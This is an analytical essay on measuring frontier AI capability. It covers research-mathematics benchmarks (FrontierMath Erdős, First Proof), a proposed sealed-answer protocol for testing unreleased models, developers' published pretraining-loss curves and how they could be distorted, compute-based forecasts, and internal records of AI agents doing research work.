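Scores this low separate models about as badly as scores near the ceiling. The benchmark can't rank the four models that scored 0%. A model that fails all 68 items could have a true success rate as high as 4.3%, at 95% confidence, which is more than Astra's measured 3%. Astra leads each of the others by only two problems, and if two equally good models differed on two problems, there would be a 50% chance that the same model solved both.

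The same model is near the ceiling of an older benchmark from the same group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the original FrontierMath. Neither benchmark would do much to distinguish a slightly better model from this one, but the Erdős benchmark, unlike the older one, will become more informative as models improve.

Repeated attempts make Astra's lead more convincing. Epoch ran the model again on most of the conjectures, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness, and it solved five at least once:

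| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 are the two from the official run. Astra also solved them in all eight further attempts, each time for less than $300. Another model as reliable on these problems would almost certainly have solved at least one. But a model that solves each half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time, so the other models may be closer to Astra than they appear from the repeated attempts.

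Epoch also completed two to five attempts on each of 56 other conjectures, 172 attempts in total, and Astra solved none of the conjectures. The choice of problems therefore seems to matter much more than luck.

The score also depends on the budget. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so the harness used an earlier model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. This gave Astra a larger budget than intended, and it disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, for $405. Epoch excluded that solution from the score. With a limit of $450, Astra would have scored three out of 68 instead of two.

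By 29 October, AI systems and people had together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, or 25%. This total combines Astra's five solutions with work by others, including many solutions from OpenAI's October mathematics release, so it isn't any one model's score. Unlike the release, Bloom's list consists of problems that OpenAI didn't choose. Even if OpenAI's internal model could have produced all 17 solutions, the other 51 conjectures had no published solution eight weeks after Epoch released the list. It is unknown how hard OpenAI tried to solve them.

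Solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models. Epoch's remedy is to drop the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This would be fair but would discard most of what the benchmark has shown so far. Without the 17 solved problems, Astra's official score falls from two out of 68 to zero out of 51, and all five original models are tied. Epoch hadn't needed to do this by the end of October, because no model it had tested had a published cutoff later than June.

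Bloom acknowledges that his selection is also subjective. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), so a single new idea might solve several at once. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead uses conjectures sampled at random from recent papers. Random sampling gives a success rate for a definite population of problems, though each success is less important than one on a curated list.

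### First Proof's first two batches

We know that problems with unpublished solutions can be solved, and roughly how hard they are. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research. They had answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, which they had never shared publicly. They posted encrypted answers at the same time as the questions and revealed them about a week later, on 13 February.

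Anyone could enter, with any model and any amount of human help. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but didn't require them, and they didn't formally grade the answers. They said the problem set was not yet a benchmark. The lack of rules let developers use models that nobody else could run. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the companies' opaque internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models. This is some of the best early evidence of a gap between internal and released models, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the models rather than from computing or the companies' mathematicians.

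The organisers ran every test in the second batch themselves, on rented servers, because they wanted complete certainty about prompts and human involvement (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They admitted only publicly available models, or harnesses built on such models, and gave each system 24 hours to answer all ten questions without further input. OpenAI and three academic teams accepted these terms.

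First Proof also tried hard to keep its problems secret. Contributors could discuss them with AI systems only through services that promised to keep no data, and could not work or consult for AI companies during the project. First Proof accepted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to pay its editors or directors. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes each, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. The test therefore used only problems that these models had failed to solve, which are probably harder than a typical lemma.

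Thirty experts graded the answers in early June, with two or three grading each answer. The organisers gave the systems animal names to hide their identities. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. In doubtful cases, the experts asked themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without checking the correction themselves.

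Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University in which several models consult one another, passed six or seven. Its main component, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed four or five. Howlett attributes the ranges to borderline answers. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

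Even when a problem's proof is unpublished, systems can still get help from earlier literature. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem that he had adapted from his published theorem about Möbius bands. Three systems solved it by translating his old proof to the new setting, and two of them reused his labels without citing his paper. An expert who knew the old proof could have done the same, so this was still useful mathematics, but it's weak evidence that the systems could have found the argument without that proof.

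The strict procedure also left the systems vulnerable to technical faults. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of such a fault, and timeouts corrupted parts of the run by Princeton's harness. In ordinary use, someone would have restarted them. After a one-shot test, an evaluator can't tell whether the model was incapable or the harness broke without examining the logs, which First Proof published.

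Results from outside the official test are hard to compare with official ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that their harness, Ansatz, passed all ten second-batch problems. But a model graded those answers, one of the ten was only a partial result, and some came from searches that the researchers had continued. They state that their figures differ from expert validation. Tao, a co-author who has praised First Proof as an independent assessment, also helped lead a UCLA team that entered the official second batch.

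### The third batch

The third batch used ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. The organisers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026, again with 24 hours for each system and no human input. Thirty experts graded the anonymous answers at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems and their base models, and the project's full report on the batch gives the scores:

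| System | Main base model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, single prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

For the first time, wrong answers lost points. The experts scored each answer from −1 to 1, counting 0.5 or above as correct, and a blank scored zero. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, submitting an answer raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. Siege withheld five answers and got three of the other five right.

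The penalty can change the ranking. MerLean submitted all ten answers and got one more right than Siege. If every wrong answer had received the full −1, MerLean's total would have been 4 − 6 = −2 and Siege's 3 − 2 = 1. The actual marks were less extreme, but a mathematician who has to check every answer may well prefer Siege, even though it got fewer right.

The base model explains only part of these results. MerLean and ProofCouncil were both built on GPT-6 Astra, but one did worse than Astra alone and the other did better. Siege's score is also a poor measure of how well Anthropic's best public model does this kind of work, because Siege ran Claude Opus 5.5 rather than Claude Fable 5.1, which ProofCouncil consulted.

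First Proof (2026) reports that the ten answers cost $1,888 with ProofCouncil and $36 with Astra. Astra's correct answers cost about $5 each, and ProofCouncil got two more correct at an extra cost of about $926 each. Both approaches had become cheaper and more successful since the second batch, when ProofCouncil cost about $3,200 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117.

Correct proofs did not always make good papers. The experts found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. They also gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative average marks for exposition.

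Ten problems are too few for small differences in score to mean much. ProofCouncil's lead of two over Astra could easily be luck. The gains of two that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each made over the second batch could also be luck, especially since the problems were different. The gap between ProofCouncil and the open-weight system is unlikely to be. They differed on nine problems, all in ProofCouncil's favour, and if the two were equally good, a split that lopsided in either direction would happen by chance only once in 256 times.

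The open-weight result conflicts with general benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. All of Humanize's answers contained major errors, and the experts judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That puts it at least ten months behind at the time of the test. Kimi K3 came out during the summer, and the lag was probably at least six months even when measured from its release.

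Long proofs may magnify a modest difference in ability. If a proof needs 50 difficult steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the proof 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it only 8% of the time. The two would look similar on a benchmark of single steps. Developers of open-weight models may also have tuned them to well-known benchmarks, which they can't do for unpublished problems.

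The harness may also explain part of the gap, since only one team's harness used Kimi K3 and MerLean's result shows that a harness can limit a good model's performance. But the experts based their comparison with older models on reading the answers, so the harness is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of zero can't show how much each cause contributed. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to learn how they fail.

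### Unreleased models at the 2025 Olympiad

The later First Proof batches were better controlled because they excluded the models that outsiders most want to measure. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, had shown that unreleased models can be tested credibly. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level. Neither company had released the model it used.

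The Olympiad's official graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its model's. Both entries received 35 of 42 points for solving five of the six problems.

Official grading mattered because 35 was exactly the threshold for gold. If a stricter grader had taken off one point for a gap in an argument, the result would have been silver. OpenAI published its model's proofs, which were short enough for other mathematicians to check for such gaps. The companies' results are therefore more comparable than they might seem given the different graders.

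Neither arrangement controlled how the companies produced the answers. Each company ran its own model, and outsiders could not count the attempts or measure the computing power used. A company whose model did badly could also have withheld the result.

The tests so far have traded control against reach in different ways:

| Test | Who runs the model | Unreleased models | Who judges the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
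| First Proof, batch 1 | Entrants | Allowed | Informal discussion |
| First Proof, batches 2 and 3 | Organisers | Excluded | Experts, blind |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Epoch AI | Only with the developer's help | Lean |
| 2025 Olympiad | Developers | Allowed | Official graders or the developer's own |

### A protocol for a model that outsiders cannot run

Organisers could combine the reach of First Proof's first batch with most of the controls of the later ones. They would need a way to commit to the answers without revealing them. A cryptographic hash does this by turning a file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a different file that matches it. The protocol would run as follows:

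1. Mathematicians contribute solved but unpublished problems, and a referee checks each solution. Nobody enters the problems into an AI service that keeps data.
2. The organisers combine the answers and the marking rules into one file, add a long random string and publish the file's hash. Without the random string, anyone could work out a yes-or-no answer by hashing both possibilities.
3. Each developer registers before seeing the problems. It names the model, the harness, the computing budget and the number of attempts, describes any human role, and agrees that the organisers will publish its score whatever it is.
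4. The organisers release the problems to all entrants at once, with a deadline of perhaps 24 hours. They also run the best public models on the same problems.
5. Entrants submit one answer per problem, or a blank. The organisers remove identifying details, mix in the public models' answers and send everything to experts, who deduct points for wrong answers.
6. The organisers publish the answers, the random string, all the submissions and all the scores. Anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the answers and rules haven't changed.

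Registration makes missing or poor entries public, so a developer can't hide a bad result by not reporting it. Blind grading keeps graders from being more lenient with a famous developer. The public models' scores provide a baseline, so readers can see how far ahead an internal model is on the same problems with the same graders.

Human help is much harder to rule out. A short deadline prevents it only if people would need much longer than that to solve the problem, and contributors to the second batch reported very different solving times. A problem in lattice theory took two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort. One in topology took its contributors a few hours, including a failed attempt to prove the opposite of the right answer. A company's own mathematicians could easily have solved the topology problem within a day. Organisers could ask contributors to record their solving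 times before the test, then check whether an entrant succeeded mainly on the quick problems.

Even on a problem that takes people months, an employee of the entrant could suggest a promising approach or choose the best of several drafts. The transcripts would help detect this, but the entrant controls them.

A shorter deadline gives people less time to help the model, but it also misses some problems that models can solve with more time. Astra needed 41 hours of working time to prove Erdős problem 571, and its two disproofs of problem 1 took 27 and 84 hours. All three attempts would have failed a 24-hour test unless the developer could speed the model up.

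Outsiders also have to trust the developer about the number of attempts. Astra proved problem 548 in one of three attempts. If that is its true success rate, ten independent attempts run in parallel would produce at least one proof 98% of the time. When the answer is a Lean proof, the developer can check every attempt by computer and submit only a successful one. With written proofs, it has to judge which draft is right and is penalized for submitting a wrong one, though its own experts can help with that choice too. The protocol would therefore measure what a company can do in a day with its internal model and an unknown amount of computing, not the model's success rate.

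The largest gap is that outsiders can't confirm that the model a company registers is its strongest, or even that it produced the answers. A developer that wanted to look impressive would have good reason to enter its best model, but one worried about regulation or about revealing a dangerous capability could enter a weaker model or stay away. A high score would be good evidence that the company has at least that much capability, but a low score would be weak evidence about its limits. Attested runs, in which secure hardware signs a record of which program ran, could narrow this gap and help count the attempts.

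Organisers would also need harder problems. The best public system solved nine of the ten problems in the third batch, and each of the ten was solved by at least one system, so even a far stronger internal model could have beaten the best public system by only one problem. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year, and harder questions tend to have longer proofs, which take experts longer to grade. Organisers could get around this by adding open problems with Lean statements, as in FrontierMath Erdős. These problems would have no answers to seal, but organisers could publish a hash of the problem list when developers register and reveal the list when the test starts.

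## Figures that developers publish about their own models

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published several years of pretraining loss figures, including figures for some unreleased models. Outsiders could not have produced these figures because the calculation requires the model as it was after pretraining, the first stage of training, and the companies don't offer that version to the public. OpenAI's figures also require a private set of code. Companies have also published records of how often AI completes their own researchers' tasks. Outsiders can't rerun any of these measurements, but they can check whether the figures agree with each other and with public data.

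### How pretraining loss is calculated

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator repeats this for the other tokens being predicted, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results.

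Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 5%. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.00. A better model that gave "chocolate" 10% would have a loss of 1.77. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that loss is central to understanding progress in AI. In his view, developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. Loss also avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. It includes every token in the test text, from trivial ones to ones that few experts could guess, so it doesn't run out of hard items as quickly as a benchmark does. Kaplan agrees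 that loss is an excellent research tool, for example when forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

But loss has a floor, because some parts of a text, such as an arbitrary variable name, are unpredictable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that Pachocki lists the unknown floor as one of his measure's difficulties. The higher the floor, the bigger a given improvement looks. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.73. That removes about 19% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.60, but only about 7% if it is 0.30.

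### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published figures for 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an internal model from November. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, while the internal model's loss of 0.732 corresponds to 48%.

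Most of the fall happened in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

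Some of the early flatness may be a measurement artifact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more of the text, and a model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 did would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's published loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.86 on the old tokenizer, a clear improvement that doesn't show in the published curve. Correcting for such a difference would make the earlier trend steeper and the break in 2026 less sharp, but the tokenizer couldn't account for the large fall after the break unless OpenAI changed it again.

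The philosopher Toby Ord is also concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data. thezvi, who wrote the post, doubts that this explains the curve. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained its newer models on more code. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in their training data. A larger share would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase without necessarily improving the model's predictions of, say, medical papers. Losses on several kinds of text would help settle this, and OpenAI could publish them without revealing the texts.

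### Why the companies' levels cannot be compared

Anthropic's loss figures run from 0.313 for Claude 1, released in March 2023, to 0.225 for an internal model from November 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. If Anthropic's figures were in the same unit as OpenAI's and on similar text, they would imply that Claude 1 predicted text far better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out more than three years later.

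Equally good predictions can have very different loss figures, depending on the unit. Suppose a model's total loss on a file of 1,000 characters is 250 nats. If the tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, the loss is 1.00 per token, about the same as GPT-3.5's. If it splits the file into 330 tokens, the loss is 0.76 per token, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. The loss per character is 0.25 in both cases, which is in the range of Anthropic's figures, so Anthropic may be reporting loss per character or per some similar unit.

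Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes removes the effect of the tokenizer, but the result still depends on the text. Code is full of repeated names and closing brackets that a model can guess easily, and one company's code may be more repetitive than another's. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset to evaluate all the leading companies' models. The dataset would have to stay private, since a model trained on it would predict it too well. Even then, a company that had trained on more text of the same kind would have an advantage.

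METR noted that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. So the sharper break in OpenAI's curve isn't good evidence that OpenAI made more progress in pretraining overall.

### Equal losses and very different capabilities

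Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good result. He compared OpenAI's published losses with the scores of the same models on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
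| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, although their losses differ by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. Ranking these models by loss would put GPT-4.5 ahead of both o1 and o3.

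This argument uses one company's private index to interpret another company's private measurements, but outsiders can check part of it. On Epoch AI's public index, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, with a 90% interval for o3 of 145.3 to 148.5. Anthropic's figure for o1 is almost the same, and its figure for o3 is about two points higher, just outside the interval. Kaplan's point would still hold with 147. Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 represent about a year and a half of progress that barely showed up in the loss.

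In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index, called MCI, shows a break in trend then. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs. A model that gains a lot from thinking for longer can do better on benchmarks even if its individual predictions hardly improve. The balance between predictive ability and the ability to use longer outputs has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and both indexes let models vary how much they write. The note presents this as a possible explanation and had less review than METR's usual reports. One way to test it would be to give every model the same short output limit. If the explanation is right, the break should then also appear in benchmark scores.

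Anthropic's figures contain both patterns. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. In 2026, however, the two measures moved together fairly closely:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
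| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line from Fable 5 to the November internal model comes within about 3.5 points of every other score. So if a company's later training methods stay similar, its loss figures give a decent rough estimate of what a new model can do. Ranking similar models by loss can still put them in the wrong order, since the August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. An outsider who knows only the loss also can't tell whether the later training has changed, and the Sonnet models show how far off the estimate can be when it has.

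The last row also gives some idea of the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. Insiders had told Axios only that the internal models were "far more powerful". According to 机器之心, Kaplan confirmed that the internal model with the lowest loss was the strongest one in use inside the company. It scored 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2. That lead equals about six months of progress at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, or about three months at the rate of Anthropic's own releases, which gained 7.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September. The lead is substantial but doesn't put the internal model in a different class. This comparison leaves out any stronger model that Anthropic had trained but wasn't yet using, and a few points near the top of the scale might matter more for dangerous capabilities than the same number lower down.

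For OpenAI, the only available figure is the difference in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and the November internal model, which is 0.029. This is a little over two months of progress at the rate loss has declined since February 2026, but about 16 months at the earlier rate. The two-month estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the recent rate is the right one to use.

Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in their public configuration, and it had no score for OpenAI's internal model. The table is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the two companies.

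### How a developer could distort its loss

A company that wanted a model to look less capable could easily raise its reported loss. 机器之心 lists several methods that Kaplan describes. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the model's weights near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change how they do this. They could add other training goals alongside prediction, or switch to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train the model on next-token prediction in the usual way. They could also let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. None of these changes has to make the finished model less capable after reinforcement learning.

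Kaplan thinks an index based on finished models is harder to distort in this way. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the company loses almost nothing if that figure is worse. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to make the product worse or misreport the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch misreporting.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a very capable model never uses the letter Z. If it gave tokens containing a Z a probability of exactly zero, its loss on any text with such a token would be infinite. A tiny nonzero probability would also raise the loss. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test contain a Z and the model gives each a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Each one adds about 46 nats, so the average loss rises by about 0.46. The loss of OpenAI's November internal model would rise from 0.73 to 1.19, making it look worse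 than GPT-3.5.

An auditor would easily notice this trick. Larsen and colleagues propose that technically competent auditors read the pretraining code and datasets to look for subtler tricks. The auditors might also train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had deliberately hidden. In the Z example, briefly training the model on ordinary text would probably restore most of the lost performance.

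Cases are harder when the company has a legitimate reason for the change. It may train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in the middle of text, because this produces a better model. The model's next-token loss may then be worse than that of an equally capable model trained in the usual way. Larsen and colleagues accept that it could be unclear what counts as gaming, and that some training data might worsen the loss in a way that is hard to undo. Auditors can establish what the company did, but not always what its loss would have been otherwise.

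Developers have little reason to inflate their losses when nothing depends on the figures. A company that wants to impress customers or investors has a reason to report low losses, and could get them by training on text that closely resembles the test. Kaplan's worry applies once a rule limits loss. His last objection is that such a limit would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier, and that they might even move some next-token training into the later stage. This shift would also make loss a worse measure, because more of each model's ability would come from training that loss doesn't cover.

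### Estimates from computing power and past trends

When a company publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can try to estimate its capability from the amount of computation used to train it. They first estimate the number of operations in the training run. For example, if a developer has 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, uses 40% of that speed in practice, and trains for 90 days, the total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The outsiders then look at how much loss fell, or benchmark scores rose, as computation increased in earlier models, and use that trend to predict the new model's loss or scores.

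Each step can introduce large errors. If the developer used half the chips and finished in 60 days, the total would be only 5 × 10²⁵. It is also hard to tell one large training run from several smaller ones from outside a data centre. Finally, training compute is less closely related to benchmark scores than to loss.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores for models that work as agents. Some methods predicted the score directly from computing power or release date. Others first predicted a general measure, such as a rating from human votes or the main common factor in a model's results across benchmarks, and then used it to predict the score. They evaluated the methods by backtesting, which means using earlier data to forecast results that are already known. This is a sensible check,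 but it can only cover models with published scores. An internal model may differ from those in ways that affect the forecast, for example because the company developed a new training method for it.

Anthropic's disclosures in December showed that the inputs had often been wrong as well. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that people often overestimate the computing power used to train its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explains this by attributing most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

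Suppose new methods need only a quarter as many operations as old ones to reach the same performance. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations then performs like an older model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. An outside analyst who assumes the developer used the old methods will overestimate the computing power by a factor of four if working from the model's performance, or underestimate its performance if working from the true computing power. Underestimating performance is the more dangerous error when assessing an unreleased model, because a modest training run could produce a surprisingly capable one.

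This also matters for laws that use computing power to decide which models need oversight. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The total for a single training run leaves out much of the computing power used for these purposes.

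Outsiders cannot verify McCandlish's statement because it is based on the company's own training logs. But it is specific enough that someone with access to the logs could easily disprove it if it were false, which makes it more credible than a vague claim about efficiency.

Extrapolating a trend doesn't require guessing how much computing power was used. Epoch's index gave o3 a score of 147 in April 2025, and a gain of 14 points a year would put the best public model at about 169 in November 2026. On AECI, Fable 5.2 scored 179 and Anthropic's internal model scored 186. The two indexes agreed well on o1 but may have diverged since, so the size of the extrapolation's error is uncertain. If they still roughly agree, the extrapolation was about nine months behind for the best public model and over a year behind for the internal one.

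One reason may be that different companies sped up at different times. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of pace only from late 2025. Each company's models sped up once and then took the lead. If this is right, anyone estimating an internal model's capability should extrapolate from that company's own releases rather than from the industry trend, which mostly tracks whichever company is ahead and would not have shown Anthropic's acceleration until its models took the lead.

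An analyst can also use one published figure to predict another. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* does this by fitting the past relationship between Anthropic's index and METR's time horizons. But Anthropic calculated its estimate for Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches. The paper notes that all the values on Anthropic's new plot had changed slightly, which meant recalculating the relationship. The changes were small, but they came from an internal choice that outsiders knew about only because Anthropic mentioned it.

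### Records of AI at work inside companies

Developers can also see how their models perform on real work, which no benchmark fully reproduces. For its September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and looked for evidence of whether the coding agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths.

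OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which could significantly distort the success rate. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The people who gave the agents their tasks also helped them during the work. In the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Those successes reflect what a researcher and an agent can do together, so they are not comparable with results from a benchmark on which the model works alone.

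OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, writes that agents by then finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). These large differences suggest that the overall rate depends heavily on which kinds of work researchers delegate.

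Other records measure activity instead of success. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at public prices, and agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday. These figures show that staff find the agents useful enough to run constantly, but don't measure the agents' ability. OpenAI cautions that such indicators are easy to collect and hard to interpret. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began, but they also had more computing power.

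Anthropic has published similar figures, and the main one is in the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Writing a large share of the code doesn't imply an equally large effect on research. If programming takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, a project still takes 65% of the original time, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast overall.

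Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to measuring a capability. It tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports results of 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but also says the first figure is how often Claude "matched" the human's judgement. If the figures measure how often Claude's choice was better, anything above 50% means it outperformed the researchers at those points, whereas even 100% agreement would show only that it was as good. The choice of difficult points could also favour Claude, since the human was most likely to have chosen badly there.

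### Why horizons at work are so much shorter

OpenAI's and Google's records can be turned into time horizons like METR's, and these are much shorter than the horizons Naam projected from the same models' scores on Epoch's index. Google's records come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At an 80% success rate, Naam's horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

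In Naam's other figures, the projection for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. The companies' estimates were therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the 33-fold gap is also relative to the 12-minute estimate, the projection for OpenAI's own models was about 6.6 hours.

These figures also help answer an objection that Naam lists among the replies to his article, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain why the gap grows from 33-fold when the projection uses matching models to 133-fold when it uses the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold gap itself, which compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's records. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing equally detailed data, without which outsiders can't tell whether its staff see longer horizons.

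Another reply is that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the projection. Converting scores to hours does add error, but that probably isn't the main cause of the gap. On METR's own longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about a working week. If the success curve has the usual shape and a slope of 1, its 80% horizon is about ten hours, even longer than Naam projected. Errors in METR's human times don't close the gap either. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, would only reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 14.

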